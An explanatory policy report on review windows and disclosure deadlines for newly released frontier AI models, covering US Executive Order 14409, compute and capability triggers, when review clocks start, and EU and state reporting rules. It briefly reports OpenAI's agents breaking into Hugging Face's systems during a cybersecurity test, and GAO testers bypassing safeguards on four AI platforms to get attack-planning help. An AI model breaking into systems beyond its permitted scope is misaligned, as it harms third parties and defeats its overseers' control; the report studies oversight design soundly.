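# Regulatory review windows for newly released frontier AI models

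## What a review window is and which delays it has to cover

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at its release. A review window is a set period before release, after it, or both, in which a regulator or evaluator may examine such a model and respond. In June 2026, the American law and policy journal Just Security used the term for a voluntary scheme in US Executive Order 14409 that offers the government up to 30 days with certain models (an earlier draft had 90).

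A review window has a fixed length, unlike ordinary oversight, in which officials can study a model whenever they get access to it and for as long as they like. A deadline requires an estimate of how much a reviewer can do in that time and a decision about what happens if that isn't enough. Both depend on how models reach the public and who can examine them during that process.

### From the end of training to general release

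At first only the developer can examine the model. Training starts with pre-training on a very large body of text, followed by post-training, which turns the result into an assistant that follows instructions. During training, the developer saves copies of the model ("snapshots") and tests them, sometimes using a version without safeguards to get a better idea of what a malicious user could do with the model. Staff then start using the model inside the company. Outside testers may get access around this point, followed by a limited group of customers or partners. General release, if it happens, comes last. In a staged release, the developer releases the model to the limited group first and to wider groups later.

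Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, went through most of these stages on known dates. Anthropic reports in the model's *System Card* (2026), the developer's document on its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards, that early signs from training worried the company enough to hold a 24-hour internal review before its staff used the model widely. It had never held such a review before. Internal use began on 24 February. External groups, including government organisations, tested the model for risks including cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic decided against general release. On 7 April it published the card and announced access for a small number of partners, for defensive security work only. The partner release came 42 days after the first internal use, and the only fixed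 review period Anthropic describes in that time is the 24 hours at the start.

A developer may also release a model in stages or in more than one configuration. Anthropic (2026) later released one new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and only Fable 5 is publicly accessible. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, with paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A reviewer planning to work between the limited and general releases would have had very little time.

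| Stage | Who can examine the model | What their access depends on |
|---|---|---|
| During and just after training | The developer | Nothing outside the company |
| Internal use | The developer's staff, sometimes outside testers | The developer's invitation |
| External testing | Contracted evaluators, government institutes | Contracts and, mostly, voluntary agreements |
| Limited release | Selected partners and customers as well | Terms of use |
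| General release | Outside researchers, journalists, competitors, any regulator | Public access, or a download if the weights are open |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, which means that most outside assessment waits for general release. Developers that give assessors earlier access typically do so under custom contracts, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessors' work.

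Four outside bodies matter most here. The US Commerce Department's testing centre is CAISSI, which was called CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, until the government renamed it in autumn 2026. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of national-security risks. The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's equivalent. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and is the only one of the four with legal powers over developers. METR is an American non-profit that measures how long and complicated a task a model can complete unaided.

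CAISSI's position shows that a voluntary system can deliver a lot but is fragile. In spring 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of unreleased models, and noted that developers frequently hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had brought the number of participating laboratories to five. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The British institute's larger budget does not guarantee it access, however. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could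 withhold new AI models*, relays reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models, the second such refusal by Anthropic within a month.

### Before release, after release, or publication with no wait

A window before release keeps the model away from the public while reviewers work, so a slow review mostly just delays the release. But a model can do damage before it is released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the Hugging Face incident, in which the company's AI agents compromised another company's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that harm can arise even when a model never reaches an outside user, and they want auditors to look at internal use as well. A window that opens a month before launch may therefore open well after the risk begins.

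With a window after release, reviewers can study the model as people use it, including with the tools and workarounds the public has developed. They don't need the developer's permission to start. But the public already has the model, so a slow review prolongs the public's exposure to any risks it poses. For an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, the exposure is permanent because nobody can recall the copies. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI assessed it afterwards, according to the NIST page.

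Under a duty to publish with no waiting period, a developer can release a model whenever it likes, provided it also publishes the required information. Authorities act later under whatever powers they have. Supporters of this approach can point out that governments can act without a review window, as the US government did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 after its release. The Brennan Center (2026) called that ban chaotic, which is roughly the argument for having a review window, since a developer can at least plan around a period it knows about in advance.

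### Three kinds of disclosure

All three arrangements depend on several kinds of information from developers. Technical disclosure covers what a model is and can do, and includes research papers, evaluation results, the weights themselves, and system cards such as the one for Mythos Preview. Commercial disclosure covers price, availability, customers or adoption, such as the news that Astra would go first to a limited set of organisations. Incident disclosure covers cases where a model has caused harm, been misused or acted outside its permitted scope, such as OpenAI's account of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

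A single post can contain several kinds of news. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives benchmark scores, explains who will get access first, and discusses what the company learned from the Hugging Face incident. A regulator, an investor and a security engineer could each take a different piece of news from it.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) divides the information differently, into development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations, to settle who should receive each kind. Commercially sensitive details of development would go only to government, while information on risks and mitigations would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports. For timing, the split into technical, commercial and incident disclosure is more useful, because the people who must act may understand one kind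 much sooner than another. The paper also makes the important point that near misses should count as incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers only tangible harms from deployed systems, so a regulator relying on records like these learns of a danger only after it has hurt someone.

### Five delays between a risk and a response

The time from a risk's existence to an effective response divides into five delays.

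1. Disclosure: from the point where the risk exists, often when a capability first appears in training, until information about it reaches someone outside the developer who could act.
2. Comprehension: from the information being available until those people understand its significance. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, share prices took about a week to fall.
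3. Evaluation: from the start of testing until there is a finding solid enough to use.
4. Decision: from the finding until someone with authority chooses a response.
5. Implementation: from the choice until it takes effect, for instance when the developer withdraws access or a software maker ships a repair.

This division is approximate. Comprehension and evaluation overlap because testing a model is one of the main ways people come to understand it. Implementation can depend on people who had no part in the review. During OpenAI's tests, for example, Astra found and used two previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and the company then had to report them to the maintainers of the affected software, who have their own repair schedules.

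The delays are separated here because they have different remedies. Kolt and colleagues list four things a government body needs before it can use developers' reports: information security, technical competence, governance capacity (resources plus legal authority) and independence. Poor security gives developers a reason to hold information back, which delays disclosure. Technical competence determines how long comprehension and evaluation take. An agency without legal authority will stall at the decision, however much extra testing is done.

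Evaluation is the most obvious delay that a review window has to cover, but it can be a small part of the total. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, tried to get four public AI platforms to help plan attacks. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they bypassed the safeguards and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO dated its report 16 October and released it to the public on 18 November. Even if the tests ran to the last day of spring, nearly four months passed before the report was dated, and another 33 days before the public could read it. Hands-on testing therefore accounted for little of the delay, although this comparison somewhat understates the time needed for evaluation. The investigators also consulted experts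 to check whether the plans would work, and GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance.

The delays can also overlap. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level on its own scale, and that it was pausing internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did not announce a firm finding that Astra met that threshold until 1 September, so part of its response was under way 25 days before the announcement. OpenAI was acting on its own tests of its own model. Responding this early would be harder for a regulator who must first be told about the risk and then persuaded of it.

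### One invented model, two timelines

Suppose a developer finishes training a model called Heron on day 0, and Heron can already break into systems that the developer assumed were secure. The two timelines below use the same invented lengths and differ only in their starting days.

| Delay | Length | One after another | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 20 days | Days 0–20 | Days 0–20 |
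| Comprehension | 10 days | Days 20–30 | Days 15–25 |
| Evaluation | 15 days | Days 30–45 | Days 10–25 |
| Decision | 10 days | Days 45–55 | Days 20–30 |
| Implementation | 15 days | Days 55–70 | Days 20–35 |

In the first timeline nobody outside the company hears anything until the full report arrives on day 20, and each step waits for the one before it. The total is a plain sum:

$$20 + 10 + 15 + 10 + 15 = 70 \text{ days}$$

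In the second case, evaluators get access to Heron on day 10 and officials get draft chapters of the report on day 15. The agency works out its options while the last tests run, and the developer starts building the most likely safeguard before the decision is final. The response takes effect on day 35, even though each delay is as long as before. If the developer had released Heron on day 20, the public would have been exposed for 50 days in the first case and 15 in the second.

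If the evaluation period doubles to 30 days, the first timeline grows to 85 days and the second to 50. The testers may well find more, which can matter a lot, since a prompt decision that overlooks a danger helps nobody. But the other four delays still add up to 55 days of work.

A longer review window can still close before the regulator decides if the evaluators spend the added time on testing. In the first timeline, a 30-day window that opens when the report arrives on day 20 closes on day 50. The finding is ready on day 45, but the decision isn't due until day 55, five days after the window closes. Adding 15 days moves the closing date to day 65. If the evaluators use all of the extra time for testing, they finish on day 60 and the regulator decides on day 70, again five days too late. If they keep to their original 15 days of testing, the regulator decides on day 55, ten days before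 the window closes.

Overlap also has drawbacks. The version of Heron that evaluators receive on day 10 may differ from the one that goes on sale, and some tests will need repeating on the final version. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to specify which results came from earlier snapshots and which from the last one. Overlap also requires the developer to be willing to show unfinished work to a government, and a safeguard built before the decision may turn out to be the wrong one.

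### The choices a designer has to make

Anyone setting up a review window first has to choose a trigger, the test for which models the window covers. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* lists this question first. The American framework was still unpublished in mid-October 2026, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders could not determine which models it covered.

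When a review period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. For Mythos Preview, a period starting at first internal use would have begun 42 days before one starting at partner release, a gap longer than the entire American review period. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a law firm's guide, notes that the American period comes before the developer shares a model with trusted partners, and that public release typically follows the partner phase. The wait for public release can therefore be longer than the review period itself.

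Required disclosures do the most to shorten the first two delays. In Heron's case, early access and draft chapters accounted for much of the 35 days saved, and neither involved a longer window. A longer window mainly adds time for evaluation and decision. On day 50 of the sequential timeline, the regulator has a finding but no decision, and the default at expiry determines whether the release goes ahead or waits.

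The last choice is whether anyone can reopen a finished review, and on what grounds. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as developers adjust models and the software around them. They propose that findings come with explicit conditions of validity and lapse when those conditions fail, with new reviews after major changes or serious incidents. Developers also revise their own documents. On 25 June 2026 Anthropic corrected the executive summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing its description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. This correction was small and lowered the stated risk, but a reviewer with no power to reopen a closed review would be no better able to respond to a large correction that raised it.

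## Choosing which models are reviewed and when the clock starts

The American review window comes from a few lines of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defending government and infrastructure computers. Section 3 covers frontier models, and it settles less than press accounts suggest.

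### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to set up the scheme: the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to develop a classified process for benchmarking a model's cyber capabilities and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to select "trusted partners", who get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure.

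The NSA's director makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. Read literally, this means determining the threshold, but Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) takes it to mean deciding which models meet the threshold. The NSA will probably do both. The order sets no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered, so the wait for an answer is added to the 30 days.

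The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it significant that this role went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Agencies had fought over the role. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), the Commerce Department wanted to keep the lead through CAISI, whose experts may not have access to the classified information needed to assess some risks.

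Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Section 3 therefore creates no such power, but it leaves in place any power the government has from elsewhere to restrict releases. In the same month, the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5. Kahn relays that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos even before the order. It did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although that model was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. A written trigger for review would at least make such differences in treatment easier to challenge.

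### The 30 days end at partner release

Under the order, a developer can offer the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes this as 30 days before public release, as does much of the other coverage. The two dates are the same only when a developer has no partner stage. If partners receive a model three weeks before the public does, the government could receive it up to 51 days before public release. The order doesn't mention government access after partners receive the model, so it is unclear whether officials could keep testing during those three weeks.

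Ending the period at partner release works even for a model that never goes on general release, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A period counted back from public release would have had no date to count from. If a developer releases a model straight to the public, there is no partner release date, although officials would presumably use the public release date instead.

"Up to" makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer that offers three days is still within the wording. The period also depends on the developer's planned release date, and the order has no rule for what happens if that date changes.

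The word "other" implies that the government is itself one of the trusted partners, and it's unclear who else qualifies. Before the signing, a technology industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) asked whether a long American review period would stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. Under the signed text, this depends on whether an allied institute counts as a trusted partner. If it does, its tests would come after the American ones and add to the total wait.

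### How 90 days became 30

The May draft, which Gizmodo printed in full in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, gave the government up to 90 days, with the same end point. CNN's *White House Postpones Executive Order On A.I* reports, citing two sources, that some of the companies involved preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days.

The case for 90 days was mostly that it would leave time to fix security flaws. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reports that the Pentagon would use the time to examine security-focused models, secure its own systems and warn other organisations about flaws. This work takes much longer than finding out whether a model is dangerous. An agency might establish in two weeks that a model can break into hospital software and still need months to get the software fixed.

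David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, feared that voluntary vetting would become a licensing regime in practice and slow down releases, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Kahn reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop competing models, also called Trump. On 21 May, when executives were already travelling to the signing ceremony, Trump called it off and told reporters that the order could get in the way of America's lead over China. OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated support for the voluntary scheme.

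Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked for the government to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 79% favoured testing before release and 87% favoured a government power to block models that threaten national security. Both demands are for a government able to refuse a release, rather than for a longer voluntary period.

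Twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed a version with a 30-day period. WIRED reports few substantive changes apart from the shorter period, and comparing the two texts confirms this. The only other significant change in section 3 adds the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to the officials to be consulted. The clause disclaiming mandatory licensing is identical. The shorter period therefore partly met Sacks's objection about delay, but the signed order added nothing to address his fear of compulsion. The White House did try to reassure critics in a social media post, quoted by Fortune (2026): "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

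Thirty days appears to be a compromise between negotiating positions. Nobody involved has published an estimate of how long the tests or repairs would take.

### A framework that few people have read

The framework was supposed to fill in the details. The White House announced on 3 August that it was complete but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the White House didn't have to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified.

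Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended briefings. In Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), several of them say a model is covered if it meets three conditions: it is closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights; it has state-of-the-art capabilities; and it poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the second or third condition. Under the order, by contrast, coverage depends on cyber capability, and open models are not exempt.

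The open-model exception is hard to justify on safety grounds, because only a review before release can prevent an open-weight model's spread. The practical argument for it is better. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy points out that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. Their developers have little reason to seek the US government's favour. But an American developer could also stay outside the framework by publishing its model's weights.

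Even the companies at the briefings had trouble with the definition of a new frontier model. They could not scan or photograph the document, and a source in Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) summarises the government's definition as "you know what I mean". Semafor reports a concern in the industry that firms without a briefing might not volunteer because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the preview largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

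On 9 September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the White House framework to be published, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They argued that the government has a "fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of the review (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished the next day, and Conner reported the same in mid-October.

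There is no sign that this had changed by early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that administration officials met six companies on 3 December, but the dates they announced concerned the Accord, a separate voluntary pact on companies' internal controls and outside auditors.

Some secrecy is defensible. If the test questions were public, developers could train on them, and attackers could infer from a published threshold roughly which skills the government considers dangerous. Neither argument applies to the rules on when the period starts, how a developer asks for a designation, or who the trusted partners are.

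### Training compute as a trigger

Other laws set a public threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold for frontier models ten times higher, at $10^{26}$ operations, and counts the developer's later fine-tuning as well as the original training.

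The main attraction of compute is how early a developer can predict coverage. Take an invented cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. It reaches the European threshold in

$$\frac{10^{25}}{100{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 250{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 2.9 \text{ days}$$

and the Californian one in about 29 days. If training lasts 90 days, the European notice is due by day 17 at the latest, which is 73 days before training ends. Since developers plan their computing budgets in advance, the two weeks will usually start even earlier. (The notice doesn't open a waiting period before release. It brings the model under the Act's duties for models with systemic risk.)

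However, training compute is a poor measure of danger. A small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one can fall below a compute threshold, unless the rule also counts the operations spent on the larger model. Training compute also doesn't reflect improvements made after training, such as connecting the model to better tools or letting it work on a problem for longer. A fixed threshold becomes outdated because dangerous skills can appear below it as methods improve, while cheaper chips let developers train more unremarkable models above it.

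A developer can avoid a compute threshold by stopping just below it or by disputing which operations count. European law partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities. A developer whose model meets the threshold must notify the Commission, which can then accept or reject any argument that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

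### Measured capability as a trigger

A capability trigger targets the danger itself, so it can cover a small, cheap model that is very good at breaking into computers. But nobody can measure a capability before the model has it, so coverage is hard to predict during planning. The American version also uses classified criteria. Ropes & Gray point out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet these criteria, and that the public gets no chance to comment on them. A developer can ask, but it must wait for an answer before it can plan a release.

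Even a developer applying its own threshold to its own model may need weeks to decide whether the model meets it. OpenAI said that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then took another 25 days to announce a firm finding. If the trigger had required proof, Astra would have been outside the scheme for nearly all of a 30-day period. A better rule would cover a model whenever the developer or the agency *can't rule out* that it meets the threshold. More models that turn out to be harmless would be reviewed, but deciding whether a model is covered would no longer use up the time meant for testing.

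A capability trigger can miss models, depending on what the tests measure and how well they are run. The text of the order doesn't cover a model that is mediocre at hacking but alarmingly good at biology. Scores also depend on elicitation, the prompting and tools that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. Weak elicitation produces scores that are too low, so a developer could avoid the trigger by testing carelessly. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for developers to aim just below it, but in a voluntary scheme they can choose not to submit the model.

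### Later modification as a trigger

Developers change models after release, so a scheme also needs a rule for when a modified model counts as new. Executive Order 14409 has none. SB 53 applies its publication duty to new frontier models and to "substantially modified" versions of existing ones. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute.

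Developers can easily predict whether a change will meet the European compute threshold, but that threshold is very high. For a model that took $10^{26}$ operations to train, a third of that compute is about $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, more than three times the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that. The term "substantially modified" could cover such a change, but a developer can't be sure in advance and may be tempted to present a large upgrade as routine maintenance.

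Developers could also avoid review by splitting a large update into smaller ones. Four updates that each use a tenth of the original compute add up to 40%, but they don't cross the one-third threshold unless the rule counts them together. Regulators could address both problems by combining a cumulative count with a short list of changes that always trigger a new review, such as removing a safeguard or giving the model unsupervised access to new tools.

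In a May letter to the White House, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) suggested choosing developers instead of models. The group argues that individual models are the wrong target for a rule because a frontier system's abilities now come from a combination of the underlying model, the software around it ("scaffolding") and computing power. A company on a list of covered developers would know before it started training that it was covered, and it couldn't avoid review by splitting an upgrade into small pieces. But a company that has never built a frontier model won't be on the list when it builds its first. A compute trigger could cover that case, since it requires no judgment about the company's record.

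### Five places to start the clock

The earliest event that could start the review period for a covered model is *notice*, when the developer tells the agency about the model. The date is easy to prove, but the agency may have nothing to test yet, and a developer in a hurry can send a one-page notice and let the period run out.

*Working access* fits the evaluators' job better. The term needs a definition, because otherwise a login that allows ten questions an hour could count. A workable definition would require that evaluators can run their full tests on both the version intended for release and a copy with safeguards removed. Preparing this may take a while in the American scheme because, according to Axios, the framework calls for high-security storage, limits on which officials can use a model, and detailed logs of who uses it.

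A *complete file* also includes the developer's own test results, a draft system card and a description of the safeguards. In EU merger control, the Commission's first-phase deadline of 25 working days starts only after it has a complete notification. Companies often spend months in talks beforehand to make sure that theirs qualifies, so much of the work comes before the formal period. An AI agency that decides when a file is complete could likewise postpone the start for as long as it keeps finding gaps.

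Starting the clock at *designation* also lets the agency control the start date. The American period comes close to this in practice, because the access it describes is to "covered" models, and somebody must first decide that a model is covered.

Everyone can see a *public announcement*, and an agency can act on one without the developer's cooperation. But it can be unclear which statement counts as the announcement. With Astra, reviewers would have had 27 days before the limited release if the clock had started at OpenAI's first warning, two days if it had started at the company's firm finding, and none if it had started at the launch.

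### How many testing days are in "30 days"

Suppose Heron, the invented model from the earlier timelines, now goes through a formal review. The developer gives notice on day 0, and the agency designates the model on day 7. Evaluators get working access on day 12 and the complete file on day 20, and the developer announces Heron publicly on day 45. The window is always 30 calendar days, and the evaluators need the last five to write up their findings. They start testing as soon as they have access, even if the clock hasn't started.

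| Clock starts at | Window closes | Testing days | Testing days with the complete file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice (day 0) | Day 30 | 13 | 5 |
| Designation (day 7) | Day 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Working access (day 12) | Day 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Complete file (day 20) | Day 50 | 33 | 25 |
| Public announcement (day 45) | Day 75 | 58 | 50 |

A nominal 30-day window gives evaluators between 13 and 58 days of testing. The minimum is 13 calendar days, or about nine working days for a team that takes weekends off. If the developer releases Heron on the day it announces the model, 25 of the 58 days fall after the public has access, which is a serious drawback.

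The American period is counted back from a planned date, which gives a different range of testing times. Suppose Heron's developer plans to release it to partners on day 42. If evaluators get working access the full 30 days earlier, they have 25 days for testing after setting aside five for writing up, as in the third row. But Axios reports that officials have encouraged companies to share models that are as close to public release as possible. If the near-final version is ready only 12 days before partner release, evaluators have seven days for testing. An earlier version would give them more time, but they might have to repeat tests when the model changes. It is probably best to run long tests on the early version and a short check on the final one.

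A designer who wants 25 testing days for Heron can get them with a 30-day window from working access or a 42-day window from notice. The two differ in who is affected by slow preparation. If the clock starts at notice, each day lost in setting up access shortens the evaluators' testing time, and the developer loses nothing by being slow. Starting the clock at working access means lost days delay the release instead, which gives the developer a reason to hurry but also holds up its release when the agency's secure computers aren't ready. One remedy is to start the clock at working access or ten days after the developer has handed over everything it owes, whichever comes first.

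## Setting deadlines for what developers must disclose

A review period that starts when the developer's file is complete only works if the developer is required to produce that file. The EU and three American states now set deadlines for developers to disclose certain information about frontier models. None of these rules creates a review window, but they determine when officials first hear about a model, or an accident involving one, and therefore how soon they can begin to understand it.

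The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how a developer of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet its duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign and must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as one template with closely matching definitions and thresholds, but their deadlines differ.

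### The deadlines now in law

The California entries below follow the statute's text in *California SB 53* (2025) from AGORA, a database of AI laws. The New York entries follow the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For Illinois, the incident and audit deadlines come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the rule for reports at release comes from the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

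| Rule | What is due, and to whom | Deadline runs from | Time allowed | Must release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Model report, to the AI Office | Placing the model on the market | None, or 15 business days with an interim report | Only until the developer has the full or interim report ready |
| EU Code | Updated model report, to the AI Office | Confirmed update; at least every six months for a developer's most capable models | 5 business days | A planned change waits until the developer has finished the update |
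| EU Code | First incident report, to the AI Office and any relevant national authority | Developer becoming aware of its model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| EU Code | Later incident reports, to the same bodies | First report, then the incident's resolution | At least every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | No |
| SB 53 (California) | Transparency report, to the public | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | None | Only until publication |
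| SB 53 | Incident report, to the Office of Emergency Services | Discovery | 15 days | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Transparency report, to the public | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | None | Only until publication |
| RAISE Act | Disclosure statement, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Due before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state | Renewal every two years, or sooner if details change | Yes, until the developer has filed it and paid its share of the office's costs |
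| RAISE Act | Incident report, to the same office | Determination that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Transparency report, to the public | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | None | Only until publication |
| SB 315 | Incident report, to the emergency management agency and attorney general | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | No |
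| SB 315 | Redacted report of the annual audit, to the public | Receipt of the auditor's report | 30 days | No |

All three states also require developers to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury within 24 hours. That report goes to the appropriate authority, such as the police, so the state's AI office may not be the first to learn of the incident.

New York's disclosure statement is the only filing in the table that a company must make before it can operate at all. It lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, but nothing about any model. Elsewhere, developers have to complete at most their own paperwork before a release. Signatories to the European Code commit to go ahead only if they have judged the risks acceptable, but they make that judgment themselves and can send the AI Office their reasoning on the day of release.

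Illinois's audits start in 2028 and cover a year of compliance with the act, so they will come too late to help with any particular release. The law firms also read the audit duty differently. Skadden describes developers sending the redacted report to the state automatically, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes them providing a copy on request.

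### Documents due at release

A report due at release is easy to enforce because the release date is public and anyone can check whether the report is on the developer's website. There is no need to establish who knew what and when. Large developers were already publishing system cards, which California and New York accept in place of a separate report, so the requirement adds little burden.

The report can come out with the model, so officials may not start reading it until the public already has access. Under the hypothetical delays in Heron's sequential timeline, their response would then take effect 50 days after release.

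In Europe the gap can be wider. A signatory may deliver its model report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office has received an interim report and considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The interim report must explain why the signatory considers the risks acceptable and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape. It doesn't have to include test results, a description of the safeguards or any outside evaluators' reports. The AI Office may therefore have the signatory's conclusion without most of the evidence for it until the full report arrives.

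California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A limited release to partners therefore counts as deployment, so the report for a model like Mythos Preview is due when the partners get it. This is a sensible deadline, and it falls before general release.

Internal use doesn't count as deployment. Instead, every three months, large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California they can choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the office has to agree to it. A period of internal use as long as Mythos Preview's, which lasted 42 days, could begin and end between two quarterly summaries.

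The European Code's deadline for updates has a similar problem, because its five business days start at a "confirmed update" and the developer does the confirming. After learning that its safety argument no longer holds, the developer first has a "reasonable amount of time" to revise the report, so the five days are probably the shortest part of the wait. The Code is much stricter about planned changes, such as further training or new tools that materially alter what a model can do, because the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

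An earlier deadline could fix much of this. If the full model report were due ten business days before release, officials would have two weeks to read it while the model was still private. Developers would reasonably object that they run their last tests on the final version, so an early report would either describe an older version or delay the launch. A draft that lists the missing tests would meet this objection, because most of what takes time to read, including the threat scenarios and the developer's testing methods, changes little in the last two weeks.

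### Reports due after an incident

Developers must file an incident report after something has gone wrong, so the report can reveal dangers that nobody tested for. Its deadline is much harder to determine because it depends on what the developer knew and when.

The European Code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights. It has ten days for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental rights. A death probably gets a longer deadline than an infrastructure failure because the failure can spread while officials wait, whereas working out whether a model contributed to a death takes longer. The developer can't wait for proof, because the deadlines apply once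 it suspects a link between its model and the harm "with reasonable likelihood".

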